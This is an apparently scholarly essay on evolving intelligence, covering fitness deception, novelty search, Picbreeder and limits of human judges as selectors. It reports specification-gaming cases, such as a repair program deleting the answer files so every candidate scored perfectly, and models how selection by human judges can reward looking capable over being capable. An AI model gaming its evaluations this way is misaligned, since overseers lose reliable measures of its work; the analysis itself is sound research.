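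Under this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. A program that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and plans accordingly, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

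A computer also cannot calculate Υ. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires checking what every shorter program does, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Finally, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. This is often harmless, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

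Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling gives them more weight. They run the agent in the environment each program defines, discard environments that take too long to compute, and average the rewards to get the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The programs use a language with eight basic symbols, plus one they added to produce random values.

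In long trials, six kinds of agent ranked as the researchers expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, simple learners scored higher, and an approximation of AIXI scored highest. The results held when the researchers made small changes to the language, but they tried only one basic design, so it is still unclear how much the scores depend on that design.

Comparisons with humans are less reassuring. Legg and Veness mention a related test, with small random environments, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes simple programs, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored about as well as humans on ordinary IQ tests. A search that selected by IQ score would keep programs like these.

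Legg and Veness used AIQ to compare finished agents and did not evolve any. As a fitness function, AIQ would have a clear advantage over a reward for EQU alone, because many of its environments are simple enough for a crude agent to earn something. But it gives harder environments less weight, whereas Lenski and colleagues gave harder functions more reward. It would also take a lot of computation. Testing one agent in 10,000 environments for 100,000 interactions each takes a billion interactions, so a population of 100 would need 100 billion in every generation.

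In preliminary experiments, Yaeger and colleagues tried selecting for a measured property of the brain, using the complexity measure C as Polyworld's fitness function. Average complexity rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the ordinary runs, but the agents spent their lives spinning. The researchers suspect that spinning raised C by filling the agents' vision with varied and related signals.

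### When intelligence pays

Learning takes time, and an organism makes mistakes while it learns. If the right response never changes, a reflex can produce it without those mistakes. The correct output for EQU was the same in every generation, and the organisms evolved a fixed skill. In the trail experiment, the turn cues changed at every birth, and some organisms learned them. But most of these organisms could learn the cues only once, because their ancestors had never needed to relearn them within a lifetime.

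Pontes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the two turn cues swapped meanings late in the trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn, and in 10 of those, organisms could relearn repeatedly. None of the 200 populations in the first experiment had evolved repeated relearning. That comparison is weak evidence, because only 50 of the 200 had used the same kind of trail, and even in the second experiment only about one population in 90 evolved repeated relearning. But two populations in the first experiment had evolved learners that could handle any trail, and these learners failed when the researchers swapped the cues.

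Learning must also benefit the organism within its lifetime. On the nutrient trail, an organism that had learned from one wrong turn could use what it knew at every later turn. With only two or three turns, error recovery would have done almost as well. The AIQ tests show the same effect in agents that were not evolved. When Legg and Veness shortened the trials, every learner's score fell, and the approximation of AIXI, which learned slowly, no longer scored highest. Short tests favour reflexes and quick, shallow learners, which is a problem because testing each candidate for less time is the obvious way to save computation.

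Finally, the benefit of the extra machinery has to outweigh the harm it does. In Lenski's experiment, 13 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU made the program less efficient at copying itself, and most destroyed some simpler function. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 would have been harmful. Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites from some of their populations halfway through, and those hosts ended up with much simpler functions than hosts that kept their parasites. Both results concern the complexity of programs, and the evidence for brains is weaker. Polyworld's agents spend energy on neural activity, and Yaeger and colleagues have little doubt that brains would shrink if they used more energy than they were worth, as the eyes of cave animals have done, but they did not test this.

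A strategy's relevant benefit is its advantage over the next best strategy, which depends on how the experimenter scores performance. Pontes and colleagues subtracted a point for every empty square, which is why learning scored higher than error recovery. If they had rewarded organisms only for reaching the end of the trail, both strategies would have received the maximum score, and learning's only advantage would have been speed.

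## Why can rewarding progress toward a goal prevent search from reaching it?

A search that rewards progress toward a goal may never reach it, for one of three reasons. The score may provide no signal, because every candidate scores the same until one reaches the goal. The score may be deceptive, meaning that candidates with better scores are further from the goal. Or the score may be the wrong proxy, so that candidates score well without having the quality the experimenter wanted.

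### When nothing scores

When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of their 50 populations evolved it. A program that had most of the necessary parts received no more reward than one that had none, so selection couldn't favour it. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) gives two similar cases. A simulated two-legged robot falls over on every early attempt, which hides any improvement in how it swings its legs. Researchers got round this by first hanging the robot from a string. A checkers program that starts from scratch against a world-class opponent loses every game, so the results don't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

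Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has the same problem. It does well in video games that award points often. But Quanta Magazine reported that no machine-learning program had scored above zero in the jungle game Pitfall! before Go-Explore, which stores the situations it has reached and explores further from them.

### A trap with four bits

Without a signal, a population wanders. With a deceptive one, selection actively moves it away from the goal. The standard illustration is the trap function, which *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems* (2015) credits to Ackley in 1987. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* uses a version for strings of four bits. If u is the number of ones in the string, then

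score = 4 if u = 4, and 3 − u otherwise.

| Ones in the string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Number of such strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A hill climber is a simple program that flips one bit at random and keeps the change if the score rises. If it starts at 0111, it has the lowest possible score, 0, but is only one flip from the best string, 1111. Flipping the first bit would reach 1111, but flipping any of the other three also raises the score, to 1. If the climber flips the last bit, it moves to 0110. From there, adding a one lowers the score and removing one raises it to 2, so the climber moves to 0100 and then to 0000, which scores 3. Every single flip from 0000 lowers the score, so the climber stays there with all four bits wrong.

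This happens three times in four from 0111, and seven times in eight from a random starting string. A climber that tried all four flips and took the best would avoid this outcome from 0111, but it would still end at 0000 from any of the 11 strings with two or fewer ones.

Larger mutations offer limited help. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) shows that the expected running time of a simple evolutionary algorithm on a trap of s bits grows in proportion to s to the power s. The algorithm flips each bit with probability 1/s, so once it reaches the string of all zeros, it can leave only by flipping every bit at once. This makes selecting by score far worse on this problem than not selecting at all. With four bits, the chance of leaving is 1 in 256 per attempt, while a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the answer. With 20 bits, the chance of leaving is about 1 in 10²⁶, compared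 with about 1 in a million for a guess.

Researchers disagree about how much deception matters outside such constructed examples. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) cites some who think the field has overemphasized it, and also cites Whitley, who concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging.

### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is a variant that can lead to something valuable, whatever its own score. In the trap function, 0111 is a stepping stone with the lowest score. Lehman and Stanley give the everyday example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

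*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a search that rewards fast walking and happens to produce a precursor to wings. The precursor doesn't make the creature faster, so the search discards it. Stanley made the same point about computing to Quanta Magazine, saying that if someone had taken a modern computer back in time and persuaded the people developing vacuum tubes to work on laptops instead, we would have neither vacuum tubes nor laptops.

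Lehman and Stanley generalize from such cases, most fully in a second 2011 paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less the score helps the search reach it. A fitness function usually measures a candidate's closeness or resemblance to the goal. But the stepping stones to a distant goal need not resemble it, just as our flatworm ancestors did not resemble us. A long route is therefore likely to include at least one step that lowers the score, which selection by score will reject. *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), extends the argument to careers, science and education.

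A rough calculation shows how a longer route to the goal could be much less likely to raise the score at every step. If each step has a 90% chance of raising the score, every step does so about 35% of the time on a 10-step route and about 0.5% of the time on a 50-step route. But this assumes only one route. If thousands of routes lead to the goal, the score may well rise at every step on at least one of them.

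The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the examples make it seem. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time, which makes ambitious goals deceptive almost by definition. The claim is more informative if deception means that better scores lie further from the goal, but then it needs testing. In their test on random mazes, rewarding closeness to the exit worked less well as the routes grew longer, but so did every other method they tried. Stanley and Lehman also chose their historical examples knowing how things had turned out, which weakens them as evidence. People also set out to land on the Moon and succeeded, although rockets and computers already existed when they started.

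There is more direct evidence for intelligence in particular. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* describes experiments in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. The researchers adapted the maze in three ways so that agents had to communicate, remember or learn. The paper reports that when they selected agents by task performance, evolution often settled on simple behaviours that involved none of these abilities, a dead end similar to error recovery on the nutrient trail. Its proposed explanation is that cognitive behaviour often requires neural structure that brings no benefit while it accumulates.

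### When the score is met and the goal is not

A search can also succeed by its own measure and produce the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well. They were long poles with a few large blocks at the top, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air on the way down.

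Karl Sims had met a similar problem in 1994, when he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking, some somersaulting to gain extra distance. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, researchers used it on a sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received full marks because there was nothing left to compare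 the output against.

In the last case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The answer changed at random every generation, much as the turn cues did on the nutrient trail. The best networks' scores suggested that learning had evolved, but these networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network only had to reverse whatever had happened last time. This stopped working once they randomised the order.

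Lehman and colleagues connect these cases with Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The first attempt to fix a measure can also fail, as it did with Krcah's creatures, where his second measure was worse than his first.

An experimenter can often tell a wrong proxy from deception by scoring an example of what they want. In the trap function, 1111 scores more than 0000, so the criterion ranks the two correctly and the problem is deception, which keeps the search from reaching 1111. A creature that really jumps 7 centimetres scores far less than a falling pole, so the proxy is wrong and a better search would make things worse. For general intelligence, the obvious examples to score are people. Sanghi and Dowe showed with simple programs that IQ fails this check.

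### Can the experimenter repair the score?

The most familiar remedy is to stage the goals, rewarding an easy task first and then harder ones that build on it, as with the walking robot on its string. Lehman and Stanley object that someone must identify the stepping stones in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. The EQU experiments suggest that they need not be identified precisely, since a rough list of useful skills was enough, but nobody has even a rough list for intelligence.

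Other methods keep the score but also protect diversity. In fitness sharing, similar candidates divide their reward, so each copy of a common solution earns less. If 30 copies of 0000 share its 3 points, each receives 0.1, which is less than the 1 point that a lone 0011 earns. That keeps 0011 in the population, although the next step towards 1111 still scores nothing. Lehman and Stanley add that if the method measures similarity between genotypes, it may preserve many candidates that differ genetically but behave in the same way.

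*Frequency Fitness Assignment* describes a more radical algorithm, which counts how often each score has come up and prefers candidates whose scores have been rare, whether high or low. Once 0000 has come up many times, the search starts to prefer strings that score 2, then 1, then 0, and works its way back to 1111. In 3,333 runs, the algorithm took almost exactly as long on the trap function as on the ordinary problem of maximizing the number of ones. It still needs intermediate strings to have different scores, so it doesn't help when everything short of the goal scores zero.

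The experimenter could also reshape the reward. Scoring four-bit strings by their number of ones would take the hill climber straight to 1111, but only someone who already knew the answer would think of that score. Measuring closeness to the goal more accurately doesn't help either. Stanley and his colleagues tried to re-evolve pictures that people had bred on his website Picbreeder, scoring each attempt by its resemblance to the finished picture, and the results were terrible. Stanley concludes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that a better image-matching program would have done worse, because the intermediate pictures that lead to a skull don't look like a skull.

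So repairs work well when the experimenter roughly knows the route to the goal. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that no method can work on every possible problem, and this limit also applies to methods that ignore the goal.

### The counterexample of large language models

The leading AI systems of 2026 are the most serious evidence against Lehman and Stanley, because they are largely the product of gradient descent on fixed objectives. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. This training is about as goal-driven as search can be. It has produced systems that converse, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, while evolving AI from scratch has produced nothing comparable.

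Part of the explanation may be that large networks have so many directions in which the error could fall. Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero. Such a point is a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction. If the error falls in even one direction, the point is a saddle, and there is still a way down. *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) shows that if the error is equally likely to curve up or down in each of D directions, only one such point in 2ᴰ is a local minimum. That is 1 in 16 for four directions and about 1 in a million for 20, and large networks have billions of weights, each of which is a direction.

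The coin-toss argument treats directions as independent, which they are not, but more careful arguments support the same conclusion. According to *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), results from statistical physics imply that points where the slope is zero are overwhelmingly likely to be saddles if their error is much above the lowest possible, and that local minima have an error close to the lowest. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for large networks and adds that finding the lowest point would take impossibly long. Training would then reliably find a good solution, which is all an engineer needs, but hardly ever the best one.

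These arguments rest on simplified models. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as a conjecture that most local minima are close to the best one, and leaves open whether saddles or local minima cause more trouble. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) proves that some networks have poor local minima however wide they are. In sufficiently wide networks, a path leads out of each one without the error rising, but training may not find it. Even so, the theory and the success of large models together make a good case that deception of the four-bit kind is rare in networks with billions of weights.

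This explains a low error, but not why predicting text well should bring so many other abilities. Lehman and Stanley's side has a good reply, which is that the text is itself the record of an open-ended search. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) attributes the growth of human knowledge and technology to open-ended invention, and points out that language models learned from large, static datasets taken from the internet. People pursuing many different aims found the stepping stones and wrote them down. The text includes nursery rhymes and arithmetic exercises as well as research papers, so a model can improve gradually, and almost every word provides a signal.

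The reply is convincing about where the abilities came from, but it weakens the original claim. If it is right, a fixed objective can produce broad competence once somebody has collected the stepping stones, as has already happened for anyone building an AI system today. The remaining claim is that a fixed objective won't go far beyond that collection. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* predicted that scaling up training on passive data alone would soon bring little further improvement. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but developers have also relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, so the prediction hasn't been tested in isolation. Reinforcement learning is also goal-driven, and it works partly because a model that has learned from text can already solve some of the problems and so receives a signal. Learning from text is, in effect, the first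 of the staged goals.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Stanley and others also hypothesize that gradient training toward a specific objective leaves a network internally disordered even when its output is right, with single ideas split into redundant pieces and unrelated ones tangled together. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* offers some support. When researchers disturbed the network behind a picture of a skull that AI agents had evolved, the picture changed more smoothly than one produced by gradient descent, though less cleanly than one that people had evolved. However, a few small image networks are weak evidence about language models, and the hypothesis does not yet explain why networks perform so well if they are this disordered.

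A population of random programs in an artificial world lacks both advantages that language models had. Its genotypes are usually small, so there are fewer ways around a dead end, and it has no body of text to learn from. Anyone trying to evolve intelligence under those conditions still faces the problem Lehman and Stanley described.

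## What happens when people do the selecting?

A person can take the place of the fitness function. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared natural selection to the judgement of the experimenter, and expected the experimenter to be faster. A fitness function has to exist before the search starts, so it rewards only what its designer thought of. A person who looks at each generation needs no formula and can change the direction of the search when something unexpected turns up.

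### Breeding by eye

In interactive evolution, people choose the parents of each generation. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the idea in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, which describes a program that breeds simple figures called biomorphs. The user picks a figure from a panel, and the program fills the panel with mutated copies of it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) write in *Picbreeder* that many later art programs follow the same scheme.

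In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) bred plants, textures and animations in this way. The genotype of a plant was a fixed set of numbers, which limited the forms that could appear. For images, Sims used formulas that mutation could rewrite and lengthen. Visitors to his 1993 museum installation, *Genetic Images*, selected pictures by standing in front of the ones they liked, without having to understand the mathematics or explain their taste. The computer then replaced the other pictures with offspring of the selected ones.

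### How Picbreeder works

Kenneth Stanley and his students opened the website Picbreeder to the public in August 2007. A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture on the site. For each pixel, the network takes the coordinates x and y and the distance d from the centre, and returns the hue, saturation and brightness.

The nodes of the network compute simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, a node that computes e^(−x²) returns about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so any pattern that later nodes build from its output alone is symmetric from left to right. Similarly, a sine wave produces repeating patterns because its values repeat. The networks start small, and the NEAT algorithm adds nodes and connections as they evolve.

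There are about 10¹⁴⁴⁴⁹⁴⁴ possible colour images of 500 by 400 pixels, and nearly all of them are noise. Random CPPNs produce swirls and blobs instead, but Secretan and colleagues found nothing recognisable among their examples.

A user sees 15 pictures, selects one or more as parents, and gets 15 new ones. When a picture seems good enough, the user publishes it. Anyone else can then branch from it, evolving a copy while the original stays on the site. In three years users published over 7,500 pictures. The typical picture took 11 generations in its final session but 135 counting its ancestors' sessions, so most of its evolution had usually happened in earlier sessions.

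The crowd was smaller than these figures suggest. Just over 500 people had registered, and one of them had published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. Stanley later reported almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

Users also rated each other's pictures, and a picture's rating predicted the value of its descendants to some extent. A top-rated picture had on average 0.37 children that were also top-rated, about four times the average for all pictures. But most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, so if users had bred only from top-rated pictures, most of the later ones would never have appeared. Pictures that had evolved for longer were hardly more popular, with a correlation of only 0.088 between a picture's total number of generations and its average rating.

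Stanley's best-known find began with an alien face that another user had evolved. He branched from it to evolve more alien faces, but after a few generations the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels, so he started selecting for a car and got one. If he had wanted a car from the beginning, he would have passed over the alien face. He told Quanta Magazine that when he traced the ancestry of other interesting pictures, nearly all had come from something that looked completely different.

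### Looking for the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these pictures as targets for an automated search. They kept Picbreeder's encoding and mutation code but replaced the user with a fitness function. It measured resemblance to the target by comparing the grey levels of pixels and the changes between neighbouring pixels. They made 20 attempts at each picture, each with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations. A score above 0.75 out of 1 counted as a success.

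| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successes in 20 attempts | Average generations when successful | Connections in original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

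Each failed attempt at the skull went through 4.5 million pictures. The lineage that produced the skull on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total, and passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The fitness function could compare images well enough, since 19 of 20 attempts succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the simplest target and left the search only five weights to find.

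The comparison is still unfair to the automated search in one respect, because nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for a skull. The figure of 1,100 includes only the pictures along the successful line, while other users were breeding thousands that led elsewhere. Woolley and Stanley say that deliberately breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person, and that users who arrive wanting a particular image often become frustrated. They argue that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of recognisable pictures, including dolphins, apples and planets, rather than any single picture. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment measures how much fixing a target in advance hinders a search, and provides little evidence of how good people are at selecting. Six of the 20 attempts failed to reproduce even the target called Simple, which came from a random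 network in the first generation, before anybody had selected anything.

The re-evolved networks were also larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this is because a search for resemblance patches the picture piece by piece and never finds the underlying regularity. However, their published examples suggest that the settings of the search may have determined the networks' size more than the target did. The best networks shown for all six targets had between 15 and 34 connections, whether the original had 5 or 75. For the skull, the best networks had only about half as many connections as the original, so the automated search had built too little structure for that picture.

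### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the later paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Stanley rearranged the skull's evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew a skull that looked exactly the same. This experiment is the basis for their hypothesis that training toward a fixed target leaves a network internally disordered.

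The output of every node in a CPPN can be drawn as a picture, and these pictures showed how each network built up the skull. In the evolved network, the left and right sides matched from the early layers onwards, and separate nodes handled the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork in which the two sides did not match until the final layer.

They also changed the networks' weights one at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they changed distorted the picture in a meaningless way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can agree on every output and still respond differently when somebody changes their internal workings.

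Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they had faces, and had faces before they looked like skulls, so each new feature built on an existing regularity. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished picture. The way people select may also have contributed. A user who picks a parent next sees 15 mutated copies of it, and if all 15 are ruined, none is worth choosing. Users would therefore tend to abandon networks whose mutations usually ruin the picture, even without looking inside them.

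The evidence is striking, but it covers only three pictures. The researchers also chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set. Only the evolved skull had human selectors, random mutation and a network that grew, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Kumar and colleagues think the lack of a fixed goal may have mattered more than the use of NEAT, because NEAT produced larger networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it targets. That support is weak if the search settings determined the networks' size.

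Kumar and colleagues also didn't train one network on many different skulls, which might force it to learn that skulls are symmetrical. Training a large language model is closer to that situation. As a sign of disorder in these models, they report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether it has one general way of adding or has merely seen enough examples to hide the gaps.

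### Tired users and small populations

People get tired, so sessions of interactive evolution are short. They normally last 10 to 20 generations, according to a 2001 survey by Hideyuki Takagi cited by Secretan and colleagues. With 15 pictures on the screen in each generation, a person sees at most 300 candidates, the number that the automated search for the skull examined in two generations. A small panel also offers little variety, so a useful mutation may never appear.

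Branching gets around the limit by letting one user start where another stopped. But it needs volunteers, and *Boosting Interactive Evolution Using Human Computation* points out that the task must be enjoyable enough to keep attracting them. Picbreeder had about 85,000 visits in its first three years, but it mostly attracted spectators, even though its task was a pastime. Testing a few hundred nearly identical programs would attract fewer people.

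People also change their criteria as they go along. That was an advantage when Stanley switched from aliens to cars, but it makes a search for something in particular unreliable. When several people share one population, their choices may cancel each other out. Visitors to an earlier website, the Living Image Project, voted on a common set of pictures, and the site bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. Picbreeder gave each user a separate branch, so users never had to agree on which picture was best.

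### Letting the computer propose candidates

The computer can also save people effort by looking for interesting candidates itself and asking a person only now and then. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) tests this with simulated robots in two mazes full of dead ends. A neural network steers each robot by sensing nearby walls and the general direction of the exit. The user sees the paths of 12 robots, picks the promising ones, and presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds an ordinary new generation. "Novelty" starts with the chosen robots and runs a novelty search, which looks for behaviour unlike anything seen so far and ignores the exit. "Optimize" selects robots by how close they get to the exit.

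Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms solved each maze five times. The table gives the average number of robots tested before one reached the exit:

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 attempts succeeded |
| Selection by progress along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| A person with all three buttons | 6,729 | 7,481 |

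On the hard maze, users made an average of 32 choices, or about one for every 230 robots tested, and pressed "Novelty" for 59% of them. The process took under seven minutes, including time spent waiting for the user, and was 3.5 times as fast as novelty search alone. The resulting networks were also simpler, with an average of 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3.

The users could see the maze from above and the robots couldn't, which might explain the users' advantage. To test this, Woolley and Stanley also ran a search that rewarded robots for each point they passed on the correct route to the exit. The users still needed fewer than a third as many robots as that search. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people notice subtler signs, such as a robot that reaches the right corridor only by making a pointless loop. That seems plausible, but the control supplied only one kind of knowledge about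 the maze. Users could also restart when a search seemed stuck, although the robots already tested still counted toward their total. The study involved only six experts and two mazes, so it can't establish how much a person would help where progress is harder to see.

### What a person can take in at once

The maze results support Turing's expectation in a small domain, and the display probably helped a lot. Each robot's whole life appeared as a single trail, so a user could compare 12 lives at a glance. Picbreeder goes further, because a picture shows what its network does with every possible input. As Kumar and colleagues note, nobody could display a language model's behaviour this way, since it can receive far too many inputs.

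People recognised promise in these experiments because they could see the whole candidate at once. A picture takes about a second to judge, but the evidence of intelligence is spread over time and across situations. On the nutrient trail in Avida, an organism that learns and one that only recovers from errors can make the same first wrong turn, and an observer has to watch several more turns to tell them apart. If an evaluator needed an hour with each candidate, a lineage as short as the skull's would take 1,110 hours, or about 28 working weeks, even if the evaluator never made a mistake.

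The two skulls also show how much a person can miss. They are the same picture, so a Picbreeder user would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference would become obvious in the next generation, when one produced 15 recognisable skulls and the other produced 15 ruined ones. If the offspring were minds that each took an hour to judge, the same check would take 30 hours.

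## Why does human judgement become a worse signal in later generations?

A Picbreeder user doesn't have to be able to draw in order to prefer one picture to another. Someone who breeds intelligent programs also starts far ahead of the candidates, but if the breeding works, the candidates catch up. The argument that the person's judgement will then become a worse guide has four premises:

1. Selection acts only on differences that the judge can detect.
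2. People detect fewer differences in competence as the candidates approach their own level and pass it.
3. Fluency, confidence and agreement with the judge continue to sway them.
4. Each generation amplifies whatever swayed the judge in the one before.

If all four hold, later generations become better at impressing the judge but hardly more intelligent. Judging also becomes more expensive, because later candidates need longer tests and more expert judges.

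The first premise is true of any selection, as the two identical skulls illustrate. The fourth follows almost as directly, as long as offspring inherit the quality that impressed the judge and still vary in it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the two premises about people.

### What judges notice

In many tasks, producing a good answer and recognising one take the same skills, so someone who can't construct a sound argument will often have trouble telling one from a faulty argument. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a test of this link in a language model. The model repaired flawed responses, with and without feedback from a user, and also judged repaired responses. Its judgements were 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the queries where it could make the repair only with the user's help.

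Human judgement can be noisy even when the judges and the candidates belong to the same profession. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the variation in scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The papers' level can't explain all of this disagreement, because reviewers often work outside their speciality.

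*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives the third premise some direct support. People who rated language models' answers in the study were more satisfied with detailed answers that had many references, even when the quality was doubtful. They sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which let errors go unnoticed.

The choice of judges matters too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the preferences of paid crowd-workers with those of experts. The two groups ranked a handful of AI models in the same order but often disagreed about individual answers, and the paper predicts that their rankings will diverge once more models compete. An evolving population resembles that larger competition, because many of its members are near-copies of each other.

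### A model of the decline

An invented model shows how the premises work together. Suppose that a judge's opinion of a candidate is

J = wT + vA + noise

Here T is the candidate's true ability and A is its appearance, meaning everything that impresses the judge without being ability. The weights w and v measure how strongly each one affects the judge. For a trait that offspring inherit in full, the average gain in one generation is

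gain in T = i × (correlation of J with T) × (spread of T)

The number i depends on how strict the selection is. If the top fifth become parents, i is 1.40, because their average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the population's. Let T and A vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, which mutation restores in every generation. Let v and the standard deviation of the noise both be 0.5. The gains are then 1.40 × w / √(w² + 0.5) for ability and 1.40 × 0.5 / √(w² + 0.5) for appearance.

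| Weight on ability (w) | Gain in ability per generation | Gain in appearance per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The judge is equally strict in every row, so when differences in ability become harder to see, appearance decides more of the choices and improves faster. The judge would have no reason to suspect a problem, because their average rating of the candidates still rises by 0.51 per generation when w is 0.1. But 96% of that rise comes from appearance, compared with 20% when w is 1.

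Adding judges doesn't solve this. Averaging many opinions removes the noise but leaves any bias that the judges share. When w is 0.1, removing all the noise raises the gain in ability only from 0.20 to 0.27, but it raises the gain in appearance from 0.98 to 1.37.

In this version of the model, ability never falls because T and A are independent. But a program may have to give up some ability to become more impressive, for example if it uses its limited memory for polished wording. If the correlation between T and A is −0.3, ability starts to fall once w drops below 0.15. The second premise is that w will drop, and the model doesn't show this.

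### The cost of telling candidates apart

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgements it takes to detect that one system is better than another. If people prefer the better system with probability ½ + δ, the number they need is roughly

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

If people choose the better system 75% of the time, 42 judgements are enough for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 56% it takes about 731 judgements, and at 53% about 2,900, because halving the margin above 50% roughly quadruples the number required.

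Small margins are common. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two language models' answers, 17.6% of the well-sampled pairs of models had a margin of 0.10 or less. On a similar site for computer code, the figure was 41%, even though users could see what the code did when it ran.

Later candidates also take longer to test. If early candidates need 42 judgements of one minute each, a comparison takes 42 minutes. If later ones need 731 judgements of an hour each, it takes about 18 working weeks, more than a thousand times as long. Each hour also costs more if only experts can judge.

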